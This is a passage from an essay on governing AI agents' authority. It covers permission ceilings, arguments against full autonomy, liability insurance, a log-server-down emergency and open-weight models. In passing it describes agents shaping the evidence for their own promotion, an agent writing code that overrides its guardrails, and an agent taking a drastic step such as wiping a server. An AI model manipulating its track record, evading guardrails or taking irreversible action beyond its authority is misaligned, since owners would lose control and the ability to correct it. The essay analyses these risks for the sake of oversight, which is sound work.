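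A track record is evidence about the version of the agent that produced it and the situations that version encountered. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a programming agent that moves from editing and testing code to releasing it. Neither the model nor its tools have changed, but the agent's mistakes now have different consequences. They also point out that the evidence for promoting an agent, such as test results and task histories, often comes from the agent's own sessions. This gives the agent some control over its own promotion.

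Their solution combines a track record with a fixed limit. If *B* is the ceiling that the user sets and *P*ₜ the authority in force at time *t*, then

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the authority proposed for the agent at that time. The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. The bookshop's owner might set a ceiling of $150 per refund and $2,000 a day. A new agent could start with refunds of up to $20 and move up to $150 after a thousand refunds with few errors. However good its record became, only the owner could raise the ceiling. The owner would also list the changes that the permission survives, and any other change, such as a switch to another company's model, would suspend it.

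This answers the competence view well, because a reliable agent gains freedom without anyone having to treat its record as evidence that it could resist an attack. The agent's owner still has to set a ceiling on that freedom that would be tolerable even if the record were misleading.

### A permanent limit on autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people should always keep some control over AI agents. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. After examining 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, they concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They found that some benefits grow too, but saw no clear benefit from full autonomy. They also worry that an agent free to write any code might create a process that overrides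 its guardrails.

The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. If a computer had been able to launch a response by itself, *r* would have been zero and *H* immense, and no test could have shown that *p* was low enough.

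Their definition leaves some doubt about which agents they would ban. Their table of levels puts any model that creates and executes new code at the highest level, which would include today's programming agents and the thousand that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. But the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude agents in a working sandbox from the ban. On that narrower reading, the ban covers only agents that no enforced limit can contain, and a rule based on verified safeguards would also rule them out.

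The two views differ on a future agent that has very wide authority and safeguards that pass every test. Mitchell and colleagues would still refuse to give up human control, while the safeguard rule could in principle allow giving it up. For irreversible catastrophes, the difference matters little today because nobody can verify safeguards with the confidence such an agent would require. A company can also combine the two views by permanently excluding some actions from the agent's authority.

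### Liability and insurance

Another option is to let companies deploy agents as they choose and make them pay for any harm. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) makes the best case for insurance. Insurers could charge more for agents with greater agency in sensitive work, and less if the owner installed safety mechanisms. Car insurers similarly influenced safety by pushing for airbags. Regulators would set minimum requirements for insurance and disclosure, and premiums would provide much of the remaining incentive for safety.

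Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm it could not pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a company has $50,000 in assets and runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million in damage. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500. A safeguard that costs $5,000 a year and halves the chance of damage would prevent $25,000 of expected harm a year. It would save the company only $250 a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

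The firm would also have no reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore concludes that insurance must be compulsory to solve this problem. The premium would then reflect the full expected harm. In the example, the safeguard could cut the firm's premium by about $25,000, which would easily cover the safeguard's cost.

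Before offering that discount, however, the insurer needs evidence that the safeguard works. Insurance changes who demands that evidence and who pays for it, but somebody still has to run the tests. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone risks moral hazard unless liability also depends on factors such as whether the company verified the agent's constraints. Compensation also can't make a leaked customer list private again. DeBardeleben puts the objection well by distinguishing who pays after a failure from what stops the action.

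### An emergency with the log server down

Under a system like Shajari's, an agent's authority can shrink when a control fails, so the agent could lose permission to act when acting would do the most good. For example, an agent that has worked well for a year might find an unknown account copying the bookshop's customer list at three in the morning, while the log server is down and nobody answers the phone. The log server's failure could remove the agent's permission to intervene.

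The missing log matters more when the agent's action is hard to undo. If the agent blocks the unknown account, the staff can restore access in the morning, so a mistake would cause a few hours of inconvenience. If it wipes the server to stop the copying, the staff may be unable to recover the data, and they will have no record of why the agent did it.

The owner can settle this in advance with a short list of emergency actions that remain available when the log is down. Each should be narrow and easy to reverse, and the system that carries it out should keep its own record. All other actions wait for a person. DeBardeleben likewise recommends that agents refuse to act when their authorization is unclear. Anthropic similarly asks its models to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on their own.

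If a trusted agent gained more freedom to use its judgment when a safeguard was lost, attackers would have a reason to disable safeguards. For example, an attacker could switch off the log server and then stage a false emergency.

The rule will sometimes do harm, because a real emergency may require an action that isn't on the list. Anthropic accepts a similar risk with Claude, acknowledging that it may impose restrictions it would regret if it could better verify Claude's trustworthiness. The owner can reduce the harm by adding to the list after each incident and restoring the agent's full authority as soon as the log works again.

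### A firm that cannot afford verification

Suppose an outside assessment costs $20,000, and an agent saves a bookshop $5 on each of 2,000 tasks a year. The assessment would cost twice the annual saving. A large retailer with 200,000 tasks a year and the same saving per task would recover the cost in about a week. Requiring outside verification from everyone would therefore favor large companies regardless of how careful they are.

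The shop has cheaper ways to comply. It could reduce *H* by limiting refunds to $50 a day, and test that limit in a few minutes. A restore drill might take an afternoon. The payment company could also test its refund limit once for all its customers. If thorough testing cost $200,000 and 10,000 shops shared the bill, each would pay $20 and then only have to confirm that its own limit was on.

For actions that these safeguards don't cover, the agent can prepare the work and a clerk can carry it out. Small firms that work this way would not be unusual. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil expect most real applications to stay at levels A1 to A3, where people either do the work themselves or supervise it.

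A small firm might reasonably skip verification when only its own money is at risk. But a leak of customers' addresses would harm the customers, who never agreed to take that risk to save the firm money. An exemption for small firms should therefore cover only losses that the firms themselves would bear.

### Openly downloadable models

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it on their own computer, in any harness they like. The developer can't make them set a budget or keep a log, and can't withdraw the model if they refuse. A rule that relies on developers to enforce safeguards therefore does not work for open models.

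The organizations whose systems an agent uses can still protect themselves. In Shajari's design, the program that enforces an agent's limits can run in the system the agent acts on instead of in the agent's harness. A bank can refuse a transfer above a customer's limit even when nobody knows which model requested it, and the bookshop's payment system can do the same with refunds.

Requirements that tie an agent's authority to verified safeguards offer no protection when a user needs nobody else's permission. A criminal could put a copy of widely used software on their own computer and have an agent search it for security flaws. The companies that run that software would have no chance to stop the search and might learn of a flaw only when an attack began.

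A developer deciding whether to publish a powerful model should therefore assume that some users will run it without safeguards. With *c* and *r* at zero, the expected harm is *pH*, where *p* now includes the chance that someone misuses the model on purpose. Capability has to be the main test for this decision, because *H* depends largely on what the model can do and because nobody can recall downloaded copies.
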